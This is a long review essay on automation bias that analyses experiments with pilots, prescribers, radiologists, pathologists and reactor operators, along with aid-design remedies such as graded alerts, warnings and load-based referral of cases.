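In 1992, Mosier and colleagues gave pilots a simulated engine fire and an automated checklist that advised them to shut down the engine that was not burning. According to Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx (2026), in *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?*, 75% of the pilots followed this advice, although the cockpit instruments contradicted it. With a paper checklist, 25% made the same mistake.

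Pilots using the paper checklist sometimes shut down the wrong engine too, so the automated checklist can account for only about two thirds of the errors in the group that used it. The reliability of that estimate depends on the number of pilots. With eight in each group, a difference between six errors and two could easily be due to chance (p = 0.13), but with 20 in each group, the same percentages would be strong evidence of a real difference.

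The pilots who complied almost certainly deferred too much by the earlier calculation of when a check is worthwhile, because looking at the engine instruments takes a few seconds and shutting down a healthy engine during a fire could be disastrous. Jovchevski and colleagues distinguish "weak" automation bias, in which people follow an aid without consulting the evidence against it, from "strong" automation bias, in which they know about that evidence and follow the aid anyway. The percentages don't show whether a pilot who complied showed the weak or the strong kind, because either would have led to shutting down the wrong engine.

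Jovchevski and colleagues also argue that an error shouldn't count as automation bias if the operator's workload was unreasonable. This makes the time available part of the definition of automation bias. For example, a pilot with no time to spare could make the same mistake as one with ten spare seconds, but for a different reason. Their argument resembles Moray and Inagaki's objection to blaming operators for complacency.

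### Medical students and wrong drug alerts

In *Automation bias in electronic prescribing*, Lyell, Magrabi and colleagues (2017) tested 120 Australian medical students in the final two years of their degrees. Each student read nine short patient histories and prescribed a list of medicines for each patient on a simulated hospital system. Every list contained one medicine that was clearly unsafe for that patient.

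In three scenarios, the system had no alerts. In three others, it warned about the unsafe medicine. In the remaining three, it missed the unsafe medicine and warned about a safe one instead. The students could open a standard drug reference at any time to check a prescription or an alert. The researchers told them that the alerts were highly accurate but occasionally wrong, and that they should always double-check.

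Each kind of support was tested in three scenarios: a simple one with three medicines, a complex one with eight, and a simple one with an interruption. During the interruption, students had to find and remember three pieces of information to calculate a dose. They never had to do a second task at the same time as prescribing.

| | No alerts | Correct alerts | Wrong alerts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prescribed the unsafe medicine, simple | 45.8% | 7.5% | 79.2% |
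| Prescribed the unsafe medicine, interrupted | 54.8% | 8.2% | 79.3% |
| Prescribed the unsafe medicine, complex | 48.3% | 9.2% | 75.0% |
| Left out the safe medicine, simple | 3.3% | 4.2% | 69.2% |
| Left out the safe medicine, interrupted | 6.0% | 1.0% | 59.5% |
| Left out the safe medicine, complex | 12.5% | 10.0% | 64.2% |

Compared with no alerts, wrong support raised omission errors by 24.5 to 33.3 percentage points and commission errors by 51.7 to 65.8 points. The effect on commission errors is easier to interpret, because students without alerts rarely left out the safe medicine. They already missed about half of the unsafe ones, so missing alerts explain little more than a third of the misses when the support was wrong.

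Correct alerts reduced omission errors by about 40 points. If missing a danger and needlessly omitting a medicine are equally bad, the system would have to be right in about two out of three scenarios to prevent more errors than it caused. That is close to Wickens and Dixon's 70% break-even point, though this may be a coincidence. The wrong support in this experiment made two mistakes in every scenario, whereas a real system would often make only one.

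Some students also gave the alerts too little weight. In about 8% of the scenarios with correct alerts, they overrode the warning and prescribed the unsafe medicine. Their reasons often concerned the condition the medicine was meant to treat or the patient's regular use of it.

Neither complexity nor interruptions had a detectable effect on errors caused by wrong support. However, students working without alerts missed nearly as many unsafe medicines on short lists as on long ones, and Lyell and colleagues concede that the two levels of complexity may have been too similar to affect error rates. They contrast their result with Bailey and Scerbo's finding that people monitored worse when displays were more demanding. They also cite an experiment by Goddard and colleagues with general practitioners, in which difficulty affected unaided accuracy but not the number of commission errors. That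 experiment is better evidence that people don't necessarily follow more wrong advice when a case is harder.

Students may have recovered easily from the interruptions because half-finished orders stayed on the screen. The interruptions also appeared only while students were viewing drug information, and the researchers excluded scenarios in which a student never triggered one. The experiment therefore shows what happens when a check is interrupted, but not whether interruptions stop people from checking at all.

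The exclusions also suggest that wrong alerts led nearly all the students to open some drug information. With wrong alerts, 116 of the 120 students triggered the interruption, compared with 84 when there were no alerts. But most of those 116 left out the safe medicine, and 92 prescribed the unsafe one. They may have looked up the wrong medicine, or read the right entry without taking it in, as some operators in the life-support experiment seem to have done with their readings.

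### Lower cognitive load among students who missed errors

In a second analysis of the same experiment, the researchers found that students who made omission errors had reported lower cognitive load, or mental effort, than those who did not.

This result suggests that the students who missed the unsafe medicine could have put in more effort but didn't. If they had deferred because they were overloaded, we would expect them to have found the work especially demanding, but the result was the opposite.

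The third analysis, *Reduced Verification of Medication Alerts Increases Prescribing Errors* (Lyell, Magrabi and Coiera, 2019), examined how much students checked. Students spent a smaller percentage of their time viewing information when the system had alerts than when it had none. When the alerts were wrong, less checking went with more prescribing errors. According to AHRQ PSNet's summary of the same title, students were also less likely to consult outside references with decision support, even when it was wrong. This is consistent with the high number of interruptions, because a student can open the reference once to look into an alert and still do less checking overall.

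Checking is itself hard work, which may explain the lower load. A student who looks up every medicine and compares it with the patient's history will probably report a higher load and catch more errors. The low load would then result from skipping checks and wouldn't explain why students skipped them.

Differences in knowledge could produce the same pattern. A student who knows many ways medicines can interact has more possibilities to consider, so may find the task more demanding and also do it better. A less knowledgeable student might see three familiar medicines and think there is nothing to work out.

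The result also fits the finding that competing work reduces checking. Steering a joystick takes time away from checking, whereas much of the effort in the prescribing task went into checking. A single rating of load doesn't separate the effort of checking from the effort of competing work. To test whether overload makes students defer to the aid, researchers would need to assign some students a demanding second task and others none, then compare how much each group checked.

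The prescribing experiment is therefore good evidence that people can defer too much even when they aren't overloaded, but it doesn't show that overload is harmless. The three analyses also use the same 120 students and scenarios, so they can't provide independent confirmation of one another.

### Radiologists reading mammograms

In a 2023 experiment, Thomas Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to read 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. The radiologists assigned each image a category on the BI-RADS scale, which helps doctors decide on the next step in care. Inside Precision Medicine reports that the suggestions were correct for the first ten images, which served as training, and wrong for 12 of the other 40.

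Inexperienced radiologists chose the right category in almost 80% of cases when the suggestion was right and in fewer than 20% when it was wrong. For experienced radiologists, who had been practising for more than 15 years on average, accuracy fell from 82% to 45.5% when the suggestion was wrong. Dratsch had expected wrong suggestions to mislead the inexperienced radiologists, but was surprised that they affected the experienced ones too.

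As in the shape-sorting experiment, part of each gap is probably due to right suggestions raising accuracy. For example, if an inexperienced reader would have been right 60% of the time without help, wrong advice would account for only 40 of the gap's 60 points.

The figures also imply that the inexperienced radiologists would have done better to copy every suggestion. The suggestions were right for 28 of the 40 test images (70%), while the inexperienced radiologists were right on about 62% and the experienced ones on about 71%. As in the dot-sorting experiment, people followed a lot of bad advice and also rejected some good advice.

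### Pathologists with ten seconds to decide

In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) used a working AI model, so its mistakes were real. They recruited 28 people who worked in pathology, 25 of them pathologists and most with more than 15 years of experience. The participants estimated the percentage of tumour cells in each of 20 tissue images. Two weeks later, they repeated the task on the same images with the model's prediction on the screen.

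In both rounds, a ten-second countdown ran for half of the images. There was no second task. The model was very accurate on about half of the images and made substantial errors on the rest, partly because it was trained on only one of the three collections the images came from.

Rosbach and colleagues counted an estimate as right if it was on the correct side of 25%, the minimum share of tumour cells needed for a common type of DNA sequencing. In 38 of the 560 aided estimates, or about 7%, an expert who had been right without the model changed to a wrong answer that agreed with the model's. A 2012 review by Goddard and colleagues found similar rates, between 6% and 11%, in other medical fields.

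This percentage understates how persuasive the model's errors were, because it includes images on which the model was right or the expert was already wrong. Experts could make this kind of error only when they started with the right answer and then saw a wrong prediction. If there were 100 such cases, for example, the experts changed their minds in 38% of them.

The model may not have caused all 38 reversals. Estimates of the percentage of tumour cells vary considerably, so an expert who first answered 27% might answer 24% two weeks later without any advice. A control group that made both estimates without the model would have shown how often this happens.

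The experts made the opposite change, from wrong to right in agreement with the model, only 29 times. Judged by the 25% threshold, these changes did more harm than good. But on average, the experts' estimates were closer to the true percentages with the model than without it. Both can be true because an estimate can improve by ten points without crossing the threshold, while a small change for the worse can cross it. Part of the average improvement may have come from practice, since the aided round was always second.

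Harmful reversals were equally frequent with and without the countdown, occurring in 19 of the 280 aided estimates in each condition. Rosbach and colleagues suggest that the countdown made them more severe, since the average error in these cases was 27.8 points with it and 19.4 without it. But with 19 cases in each condition and errors that varied by almost 20 points, a difference of this size could easily be chance.

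There is stronger evidence that experts' estimates moved further towards the model when the countdown was running. Rosbach and colleagues describe this as anchoring, the tendency of a number that people have seen to pull their own estimates towards it. They measured it as

dependence = |F − I| / (|F − A| + |F − I|)

where I is the expert's first estimate, A is the model's prediction and F is the final estimate. An expert who moves from 20% to 30% after the model predicts 40% scores 0.5. The average score was 0.48 without the countdown and 0.54 with it, a statistically significant difference.

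However, the measure ignores direction. An expert who moves from 20% to 0% after the same prediction scores 0.33, despite moving away from it. The researchers therefore also modelled the final estimate as a weighted combination of the expert's first estimate and the model's prediction. The weights were 0.57 for the first estimate and 0.41 for the prediction without the countdown, and 0.50 and 0.48 with it.

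Even these weights may exaggerate the model's influence. The model's prediction and an expert's second estimate are both related to the true percentage, which the first estimate only approximates. The prediction would therefore get some weight even if the expert had ignored it. The best way to find out how much would be to run a second round without the model.

Giving the model more weight under time pressure may also have been reasonable. Unaided experts were off by an average of 13.6 points without the countdown and 15.3 with it, while the model was equally accurate in both conditions. Someone who combines two independent estimates should weight each by the inverse of its squared error. If a weight of 0.48 for the model was right without the countdown, it should rise to 0.54 when the expert's errors grow by this much, which matches the observed increase. The match is partly luck, since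 these averages are uncertain, but it shows that stronger anchoring under time pressure isn't necessarily overreliance. A similar question applies to the face-matching experiment, because hurried participants had more wrong answers to correct.

Experts with more years of practice depended on the model less, which agrees with the mammography results. This is desirable if experience makes people's own judgments more accurate. But Jovchevski and colleagues cite a 1998 study by Mosier and colleagues in which experienced pilots were more likely than inexperienced ones to make omission errors. An expert can be good at judging cases they look at but still fail to look when an aid gives no alert.

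### Reactor procedures with gauges to watch

*Human Performance Test Facility (HPTF) Volume 6*, by Watkins, Grasso and colleagues, describes two experiments with a true second task, sponsored by the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission. The participants were university students with no experience of running a nuclear plant. They followed an emergency procedure for a loss of electrical power in a simulated reactor control room. At the same time, they watched 12 gauges and tapped the label of any gauge that fell below 20%, which happened ten times in each scenario.

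Scripted automation helped with the procedure but not with the gauges. It assessed, for example, whether a valve was shut or a reading had changed. The researchers told participants that the automation was highly reliable but not perfect.

The first experiment had 45 participants and compared two levels of automation. In one, participants had to approve or overrule each step. In the other, the automation went ahead unless they overruled it within a set time. Responses took an average of 7.3 seconds in the second, compared with 8.8 in the first, but participants felt more rushed. Watkins and colleagues suggest that keeping track of the time left to object made the work more demanding.

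The automated assessment was wrong on two of the 25 steps. The researchers recorded only how quickly people responded, so the results don't show whether participants let more of these errors through when the automation could proceed on its own. Trust ratings did not differ reliably between the two levels, but trust has predicted dependence poorly in many of the other experiments.

In the second experiment, 31 participants had to approve every step. The researchers varied how precisely the automation showed where to look. It drew a box around the right instrument in the easier version and around a whole group of instruments in the harder one. The automation was wrong on six of 45 steps, including some in which participants had to approve a change in the reactor's power.

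Average accuracy on the four kinds of procedure step ranged from 83% to 97%, but participants noticed only 58% of the drops on the gauges. The harder version did not reliably change either result. It raised ratings of mental demand from 24 to 31 out of 100, but overall workload stayed at about 17. Watkins and colleagues are therefore more concerned about people having too little to do than too much. People who were accurate on the procedure also tended to be accurate on the gauges. This suggests that some people were better at both tasks, but each person may still have neglected the gauges while working on the procedure.

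The results for dependence on the automation are hard to interpret. Watkins and colleagues define dependence as the percentage of steps on which people followed the automation's recommendation. But for checking steps and power changes, their formula counts correct acceptances and correct rejections, so it measures accuracy. On the 17 checking steps, the automation gave two wrong assessments. Someone who accepted all 17 assessments would score 88%, while someone who rejected only the two wrong ones would score 100%.

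In the easier version, participants made an average of 0.7 errors on the 17 checking steps. Even if every error came from following the automation, they accepted at most 0.7 of its two wrong assessments on average. In the harder version, they accepted at most about 1.2. Most participants in the easier version were therefore not simply approving everything.

For steps that required watching for a change on an instrument, the formula measures something closer to dependence, namely how often people responded correctly through the automated procedure instead of acting on the control panel. That rate rose from 41% to 52% in the harder version. But each scenario had only four such steps, so the increase was less than half a step per person. People may also have used the automated procedure more because the instrument was harder to find on the panel. On steps that required operating a control, the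 corresponding figure fell from 78% to 70%, but not reliably.

These experiments support the finding that people can neglect gauges while doing other work, but they provide little evidence about whether an aid caused the neglect. The gauges were never automated, and every group had automation on the procedure. Comparing groups with and without that automation would show whether it frees attention for the gauges or makes people less attentive to everything.

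### From simulation to real work

The engine-fire, prescribing and mammography experiments suggest that training and realistic materials don't prevent people from following bad advice. Estimating how often they do so at work is harder, because simulations differ from real jobs in the consequences of an error, how often errors occur and how well people know the aid.

No patient could come to harm in the prescribing experiment, although the students were told to take the same care as with a real patient. People might check more when a mistake could kill someone, but high stakes don't guarantee it. Jovchevski and colleagues describe incidents in the 2003 Iraq War in which the US Army's Patriot missile system engaged British and American aircraft, killing three aircrew. Investigators found that operators had complied with the system's classifications even though they saw that some of its displays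 were wrong. Such cases show that the problem can occur in real work, but they come to light because something went wrong, so we can't use them to estimate how often operators correctly overrule a system.

The rate of dangerous cases may matter even more. Every patient in the prescribing experiment had an unsafe medicine on the list, and the alerts were wrong in half of the scenarios that had them. If only one prescription in 100 were unsafe, about 8% of the alerts from a system as accurate as the aid in the machine example would be correct, so doctors would have good reason to doubt them. They would also have little reason to check every prescription the system didn't flag, because about 99.9% of those would be safe.

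Real prescribers do seem to dismiss many alerts. Zenziper Straichman, Kurnik and colleagues (2017), in *Prescriber response to computerized drug alerts for electronic prescriptions among hospitalized patients*, name high alert rates, "alert fatigue" and indiscriminate rejection as problems that make decision support less effective. The students' high rate of commission errors therefore may not carry over to a hospital where most alerts are false. Their omission errors seem more likely to carry over, because a doctor with long experience of such a system would learn that there is almost never a problem when it gives no alert.

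Long familiarity can also change how people use a better aid. Watkins and colleagues report that their participants trusted the automation only moderately after a single session, and warn that more experience might increase both trust and the risk of complacency. Experience could also teach operators which kinds of cases an aid gets wrong. The prescribing students had little chance to learn this because they saw only three scenarios with wrong alerts. To find out which effect is stronger, researchers would have to follow the same people over months of work and occasionally include cases that the researchers know the aid gets wrong.

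## Experiments on the design of the aid and the training of its users

Designers and trainers have tried to reduce overreliance by changing what an aid reports, how much of the work it does, how people prepare to use it and which cases they receive. Many of the experiments had no second task, so they can't show whether a remedy worsens performance on other work.

| What the experimenters changed | Work with the aid | Second task |
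|---|---|---|
| Grades of alert | Responding to alarms | Yes |
| Accuracy figures that users receive | Looking for people in photographs | Joystick tracking |
| Failures during training | Diagnosing life-support faults | Routine monitoring duties |
| Warnings that the aid is fallible | Searching mammograms | None |
| Advice on request | Matching faces | None |
| Questions that prompt reflection | Writing with a chatbot | None |
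| Effort of correcting the AI | Annotating images | None |
| Which cases go to a person | Classifying radar contacts | None, but a two-minute limit |
| Who switches the automation on | Four cockpit tasks | Yes, all four at once |

Any remedy that makes people more sceptical of an aid may lead them to reject right advice as well as wrong advice. If both kinds of mistake are equally bad, the remedy improves accuracy only when

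(gain in accuracy when the aid is wrong) × (1 − a) > (loss in accuracy when the aid is right) × a

where a is the aid's own accuracy. With an aid that is right 60% of the time, each percentage point lost on its right verdicts requires a gain of 1.5 points on its wrong ones. With an aid that is right 92.5% of the time, it requires a gain of more than 12. The same warning could therefore help people with a poor aid and cause harmful disuse of a good one.

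### Graded alerts

A yes-or-no alert is the same whether the evidence is overwhelming or barely above the threshold. A likelihood alarm has several grades, such as a red light for a probable fault and a yellow light for a possible one.

The 1,000 machines show how this could help. The aid raised 180 alerts, of which half were false. Suppose it could divide them into 90 strong alerts, 75 of them right, and 90 weak ones, only 15 of them right. An operator who obeys the strong alerts and ignores the weak ones makes 30 errors without checking anything. If an error loses 40 points and a check takes five seconds, the best policies lose these points on the 180 alerts:

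| Value of the other task | Yes-or-no alerts | Graded alerts |
|---|---|---|
| 1 point a second | 900 (check all) | 900 (check all) |
| 2 points a second | 1,800 (check all) | 1,200 (check none) |
| 5 points a second | 3,600 (check none) | 1,200 (check none) |

Grading the alerts doesn't help when checking them loses few points, and it helps most when the operator has the least time to check. But an operator who ignores the weak alerts misses 15 faults. If each missed fault lost 1,000 points, the operator would lose an average of 167 points for each weak alert left unchecked, and would do better to check them all even if checking lost 5 points a second.

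Rebecca Wiczorek and Dietrich Manzey compared graded alarms with yes-or-no alarms in *Supporting Attention Allocation in Multitask Environments* (2014). Participants responded to alarms while doing another task, and only some could check the alarms against raw data. People complied more and did better on both tasks with graded alarms. Being able to check improved responses to both kinds of alarm, but it harmed performance on the other task only with yes-or-no alarms. People with graded alarms presumably checked mostly the doubtful ones. Their higher compliance isn't evidence of overreliance, because an alarm of the highest grade is right more often than an ungraded one.

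Graded information has done less for people with no second task. Kokje, Lermer and colleagues (2026) review three studies in *AI-augmented decision-making in face matching* in which people compared faces and saw a similarity score from an AI system, either with its verdict or instead of it. The scores did not reduce overreliance on wrong advice in any of the studies. Only one study found a marginal improvement, and only when the advice was right. The strength ratings in Bartlett and McCarley's dot-sorting experiments made no detectable difference either. People with a single task do not have to divide their attention, so a score can help them only if they weigh it well against their own impression, which most people do poorly.

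### Telling users how often alerts and silences are right

People could also check the aid more selectively if they knew how often each output was right. Du, Huang and Yang tested three ways of giving people this information in 2020, and Schuler (2024), in *Navigating Imperfect Automation*, reanalysed the data from 60 of their participants. As in Schuler and Yang's experiment, participants tracked a drifting circle and searched photographs for threats, with a scripted aid that announced "danger" or "safe". Each person did 50 trials with an aid that was right 74% of the time and 50 with one that was right 90% of the time.

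One group learned only the aid's overall accuracy. A second group learned its predictive values. A third learned its hit rate (the share of threats it catches) and its correct-rejection rate (the share of safe trials on which it gives the all-clear). In the last 25 trials with the 74% aid, the groups behaved as follows:

| | Overall accuracy | Predictive values | Hit and correct-rejection rates |
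|---|---|---|---|
| The figures for this aid | 74% | Alerts 54%, all-clears 92% | Hits 87%, correct rejections 69% |
| Obeyed alerts without checking | 30% | 17% | 31% |
| Checked alerts | 68% | 74% | 65% |
| Trusted all-clears without checking | 49% | 85% | 36% |
| Tracking score | 164 | 175 | 154 |
| Threat detection score | 101 | 103 | 102 |

The same rough scoring calculation as before gives a gain of about 1.75 points on the detection task for checking one of this aid's alerts, but only about 0.3 for checking an all-clear. It therefore makes sense to check the alerts and trust the all-clears, and people who knew the predictive values mostly did so. They also scored highest on tracking, and their detection scores were no worse. The differences in trusting all-clears were statistically reliable, unlike those in obeying alerts, so the clearest benefit was less disuse of the aid.

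The other two kinds of information seem to have misled people. An overall accuracy of 74% makes this aid's alerts seem more reliable than they are and its all-clears seem less reliable. The third group may have confused the correct-rejection rate with the share of all-clears that are right. If so, they would have thought about three in ten all-clears were wrong, when only one in 13 was. In this group, the number of people who checked almost every all-clear rose from 6 out of 20 in the first half of the block to 11 in the second.

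In a second experiment, with twice as many trials, Schuler compared three groups of 26 people. One group received predictive values, one received them as frequencies and one received no information. The two informed groups adjusted their behaviour slightly faster, but the third learned from the feedback after every trial and performed about as well. The aid's reliability affected people's behaviour more than the information did. Operators at work may never learn that an aid was wrong, so they would need the figures more. They would also need figures from their own workplace, because predictive values change with the fault rate.

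### How much the aid does

Designers must also decide how much the aid should do. Schuler describes a common scheme that divides automation into four stages: gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying out the action. A diagnostic aid works at the second stage. Its degree of automation increases as it takes on later stages or does more of the work within a stage.

Onnasch, Wickens, Li and Manzey pooled 18 experiments in *Human Performance Consequences of Stages and Levels of Automation* (2014). As the degree of automation rose, people performed better and had a lower workload while the automation worked, but they performed worse when it failed and were less aware of the state of the system. The harm was most likely when automation went beyond analysing information to choosing actions.

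Whether the extra automation is worthwhile depends on how often it fails. In the life-support experiment by Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch, operators with the most automated aid ordered the right repair about 7.4 seconds sooner than those who received only a diagnosis. If each failure of that aid took five minutes longer to put right, it would have to fail on fewer than about one fault in 42 for the extra automation to save time overall. This calculation leaves out the risk that a late response to a failure causes an accident.

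The effect on other work reverses in the same way. Automation that chooses and carries out repairs frees attention for a second task when it works. When it fails, the operator has to take over repairs they have not been following while still doing the second task.

### Warnings

Warning users that the aid makes mistakes is easier than redesigning it. Kunar and Watson (2023), in *Framing the fallibility of Computer-Aided Detection aids cancer detection*, tested such warnings on people who had no medical training and no second task. After learning what four cancers and four benign masses looked like, the participants searched 400 mammograms, half of which contained a mass. On some images, the experimenters placed a red box to simulate a computer marking a suspicious area.

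The box correctly marked 120 of the 200 masses. In 40 other images with a mass, the box was in the wrong place, and the remaining 40 had no box. Another 50 images had a box but no mass. A box was right 57% of the time, and an image without one still had a 21% chance of containing a mass. The boxes were useful, but anyone who looked only inside them would miss 80 of the 200 masses.

In the first experiment, 20 people were told that the boxes could help them find masses, and 20 were told that inaccurate boxes could make them miss some. Which message people received made no difference. In the second, the messages were stronger and included an explicit instruction to use the boxes or to ignore them. People who received the stronger warning missed fewer masses when the box was in the wrong place and raised fewer false alarms. Correct boxes helped them as much as before.

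Kunar and Watson had predicted that a warning would preserve this benefit. A bright red box attracts the eye whether or not the viewer trusts it, so people still find a correctly marked mass. The warning should affect only what they do next, by making them more likely to search the rest of the image. Someone with a second task may not have time for that search, so the finding that the warning did not reduce correct use of the aid might not apply to dual-task work.

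One group heard about the drawbacks of the boxes and the other about their benefits, so the praise may have increased overreliance in the second group and accounted for part of the difference. A comparison with a group that heard neither message would have shown whether it did.

The third experiment put a target in only 10% of the images. The strong warning still reduced false alarms, but it did not reduce misses, which are the more serious error. The tendency to miss rare targets has proved hard to change, despite many attempts. The low target rate made the conditions more realistic, though cancers are rarer still in real screening.

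Statements about accuracy can also make people defer more. Kokje and colleagues report that in their earlier experiment, people followed an AI's advice more when they believed it was highly accurate and less when they believed it was not, although its real accuracy never changed. A warning that exaggerates an aid's errors could therefore lead people to underuse it. People may also be unable to disregard advice completely. In a study by Fysh and Bindemann, participants used an AI system's judgments about faces even after being told to ignore them.

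### Training with failures

In *Misuse of Automated Decision Aids* (2008), Bahner, Hüper and Manzey had 24 participants diagnose faults in a process-control simulation with a scripted aid. Some experienced failures of the aid during training, while the others were only told that it could fail. Those who had experienced failures checked the aid's diagnoses more thoroughly afterwards, although the training did not eliminate complacency. With so few participants, the experiment could have detected only a very large difference in how many people followed wrong advice. The second life-support experiment is stronger evidence for this kind of training, because operators who had seen the aid fail early in the session were much less likely to follow its final wrong diagnosis.

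More checking helps only if the checks are worth the time they take. Trainers have to show people failures much more often than they will occur at work, because otherwise most trainees would see none. If the aid fails on one fault in 1,000 but trainees see it fail on one in ten, they may greatly overestimate its error rate. Also telling them the true rate might prevent this, but the experiments that showed trainees failures did not test that combination.

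### Advice before or after a first judgment

People who see the aid's advice before they have looked at the evidence may anchor on it. Designers can withhold the advice until the person asks for it or has made a first judgment.

Kokje and colleagues tested advice on request with 80 people. Each person saw 160 pairs of photographs and judged whether the two photographs in each pair showed the same man. The advice came from a real AI model that was right on 92.5% of the pairs. It appeared with the faces for half of the pairs, and people could call it up with a key press for the other half. They had no second task and got no feedback on their answers.

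People asked for the advice on only 26.5% of the trials where they had the choice. Overall accuracy was about the same under both arrangements. For a typical person and a typical pair of faces, the fitted model implies roughly these rates of correct answers:

| | Advice always on screen | Advice on request |
|---|---|---|
| AI right | 95.6% | 94.9% |
| AI wrong | 70% | 77% |

Accuracy was about 7 percentage points higher on the AI's errors and less than 1 point lower on its right answers. The gain and the loss almost cancel out, because the AI was right more than 12 times as often as it was wrong. The gain was also not statistically reliable, because each person saw only about a dozen wrong predictions.

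When people did ask for advice, they followed it more than when it appeared automatically. This may have been reasonable, because they probably asked about pairs they found difficult, where they had less reason to trust their own judgment. But it means that asking for advice is not a sign that someone will examine it critically.

Delaying advice has worked better in visual search. Kunar and Watson report a 2022 experiment by Kunar in which people missed fewer cancers when the computer's marks appeared after they had examined the mammogram than when the marks were present from the start. In Hua and colleagues' face-matching experiment, people always gave a first answer before seeing the system's answer, and then rejected about half of its good corrections. Making a first judgment may keep people from anchoring on the aid's answer but also make them reluctant to change their own.

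None of these experiments measured the harm to other work, but it could be large. A person who must judge every case before seeing the advice does all the work that the aid was supposed to save. In the machine example, even when the other task was worth only 1 point a second, inspecting every machine lost 5,000 points, while inspecting only those with alerts lost 1,300. Advice on request does less harm, since people can skip it, but they must decide in every case whether to ask for it.

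### Prompts and the effort of disagreeing

Cognitive forcing functions are features that make people stop and think before they can proceed. Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) tested them on 214 people writing with a chatbot's help. Writing is a different job from using a diagnostic aid, and the participants had no second task. For each piece of writing, the chatbot produced a plan and a draft. Before reviewing the draft, one group answered short questions about the assumptions behind the plan. Another considered how the result would change if a key step were different. A third group did both, and a fourth did neither.

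The questions about assumptions reduced overreliance the most and did not increase cognitive load. Adding the "what if" questions to them was no better and may have been worse. However, users thought the "what if" questions were more helpful, so their opinions were a poor guide to which prompt worked. Ghosh and colleagues also cite earlier work by Buçinca and colleagues, in which the features that reduced overreliance most were often those people found frustrating or cumbersome. At work, people would probably click through such prompts or switch them off.

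In a 2025 experiment, *Bias in the Loop*, Beck and colleagues had 2,784 people review an AI system's suggestions for annotating images. Participants corrected fewer of the wrong suggestions when correcting one took extra effort.

The two results are compatible because the effort came at different points. Everyone in a prompted group had to answer the questions, whether they then accepted or rejected the draft. In the annotation task, accepting a suggestion was quick and only disagreeing took extra work. A system that requires a written reason only from users who overrule it would have the same bias. A designer could avoid this by making both responses equally easy, which takes no extra time.

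### When attention is already committed

If strong warnings, training with failures of the aid, and prompts reduce overreliance, they do so by getting people to examine more evidence. In dual-task work, this takes time away from the other task, and the extra checking may not be worth that loss.

A designer could require the operator of the 1,000 machines to inspect every one that triggers an alert. By the earlier calculation, if the other task is worth 1 point a second, this saves 2,700 points compared with never checking, but if the task is worth 5 points a second, it loses 900, even though every inspection gives the right answer.

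Operators may also follow the rule but inspect the readings badly. In the first life-support experiment, most of the people who followed the wrong diagnosis had already opened every reading they needed, so requiring them to do so would have changed nothing. A required check ensures that operators click on or glance at a reading, but thinking about it takes attention that their other tasks also need.

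People may also stop using the aid. When Manzey, Gérard and Wiczorek added a third task to their chemical plant experiment, participants went back to ignoring alarms, although they could still check them. A remedy that lowers trust without providing time for checks could likewise replace commission errors with disuse.

Graded alerts and predictive values avoid much of this problem because operators can also use them to see which checks they can skip. Another approach is to give operators fewer cases to judge.

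### Sending cases to a person according to load

Kaza, Le Ny and Mahajan (2025), in *Task load dependent decision referrals for joint binary classification in human-automation teams*, worked out which cases automation should pass to a person whose accuracy falls as cases accumulate. The automation first estimates the probability p that each case is a target. It then calculates a referral index, the expected loss if it decides the case itself minus the expected loss if the person decides. In their experiment, a false alarm lost 8 points and a miss lost 12, so the index was

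R = min[8(1 − p), 12p] − [8(1 − p)F + 12p(1 − H)]

where H and F are the person's hit rate and false-alarm rate when they have w cases to judge. For any given w, the best choice is to refer the w cases with the highest index. The automation repeats the calculation for every possible w and picks the one with the lowest total loss.

The participants judged whether objects on a simulated radar screen were hostile. They clicked on each object to see details such as its speed and altitude, and then followed a printed decision tree. Used correctly, the tree gave a hit rate of 87% and a false-alarm rate of 4.6%. A case took about 12 seconds, so people could finish about ten in a two-minute round, and the computer classified any leftovers at random. With 15 cases, five would be left to chance, lowering the hit rate to about 75% and raising the false-alarm rate to about 20%. These rates give the following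 values of the index:

| Object | Up to 10 cases | 15 cases |
|---|---|---|
| 40% chance of being hostile | 3.96 | 2.64 |
| 5% chance of being hostile | 0.17 | −1.05 |

Referring doubtful objects to the person helps whether their workload is low or high. Referring near-certain objects helps slightly when the person has time but does harm when they are overloaded.

Kaza and colleagues measured one group's accuracy at four loads, then compared a referral rule with "blind" allocation in another group, 14 of whom provided valid data. Blind allocation always referred seven of the 30 objects in a batch, chosen at random. The referral rule usually referred nine or fewer and produced significantly lower losses.

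Most of this advantage probably came from choosing which cases to refer rather than how many. In computer simulations, a policy that always referred the same number of cases, but chose the doubtful ones, did almost as well as the full rule. A constant load is also simpler and may be less tiring for the operator.

The measured accuracies may be too high. The researchers discarded data from participants who completed less than 55% of the cases, which removed ten of the 28 people who provided the estimates. If those people were overloaded, the remaining data understate how badly a typical person does with many cases. The experiment also measured load only by the number of radar cases. In two minutes, an operator who was also flying an aircraft might finish five cases instead of ten, so designers would have to measure accuracy again with the other work included.

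Participants never saw the automation's classification, so they could not defer to it. This removes overreliance in the cases that a person judges. But nobody reviews the remaining cases, so the method's safety depends on how well the automation estimates its own uncertainty. If it misclassifies an object with high confidence, the operator will never see that object.

### Automation that takes over when work gets heavy

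Adaptive automation shifts whole tasks between person and machine as the workload changes. In *Designing Adaptive Automation for Aviation*, Vogl, Atchley and colleagues (2026) tested a version on 24 US Army aviators, who did four cockpit tasks at once: responding to lights, retuning a radio, tracking and managing fuel. The automation did parts of this work rather than diagnosing anything, and the researchers scripted it to score about 80% on most tasks.

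Measuring workload from physiological signals in real time is still unreliable, so the researchers used a computer model to estimate it from the tasks in progress. When the estimate rose above an upper limit, the system selected the task whose automation would reduce workload most. In the "forced" version, the system took over that task. In the "voluntary" version, a switch turned red to suggest automating it, and the aviator decided. When the estimate fell below a lower limit, the system returned tasks to the aviator or suggested doing so. In half of the sessions, a panel displayed the workload estimate and the limits. Each aviator did a ten-minute session with every combination.

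| | No panel, forced | No panel, voluntary | Panel, forced | Panel, voluntary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Radio score | 48 | 62 | 41 | 77 |
| Understanding of the situation (0 to 1) | 0.70 | 0.85 | 0.57 | 0.82 |
| Anticipation of what comes next (0 to 1) | 0.21 | 0.36 | 0.72 | 0.54 |
| Multitasking efficiency | 0.62 | 0.64 | 0.76 | 0.83 |
| Share of gaze on the fuel task while automated | 18% | 12% | 33% | 14% |
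| Self-rated workload (0 to 100) | 61 | 62 | 62 | 60 |

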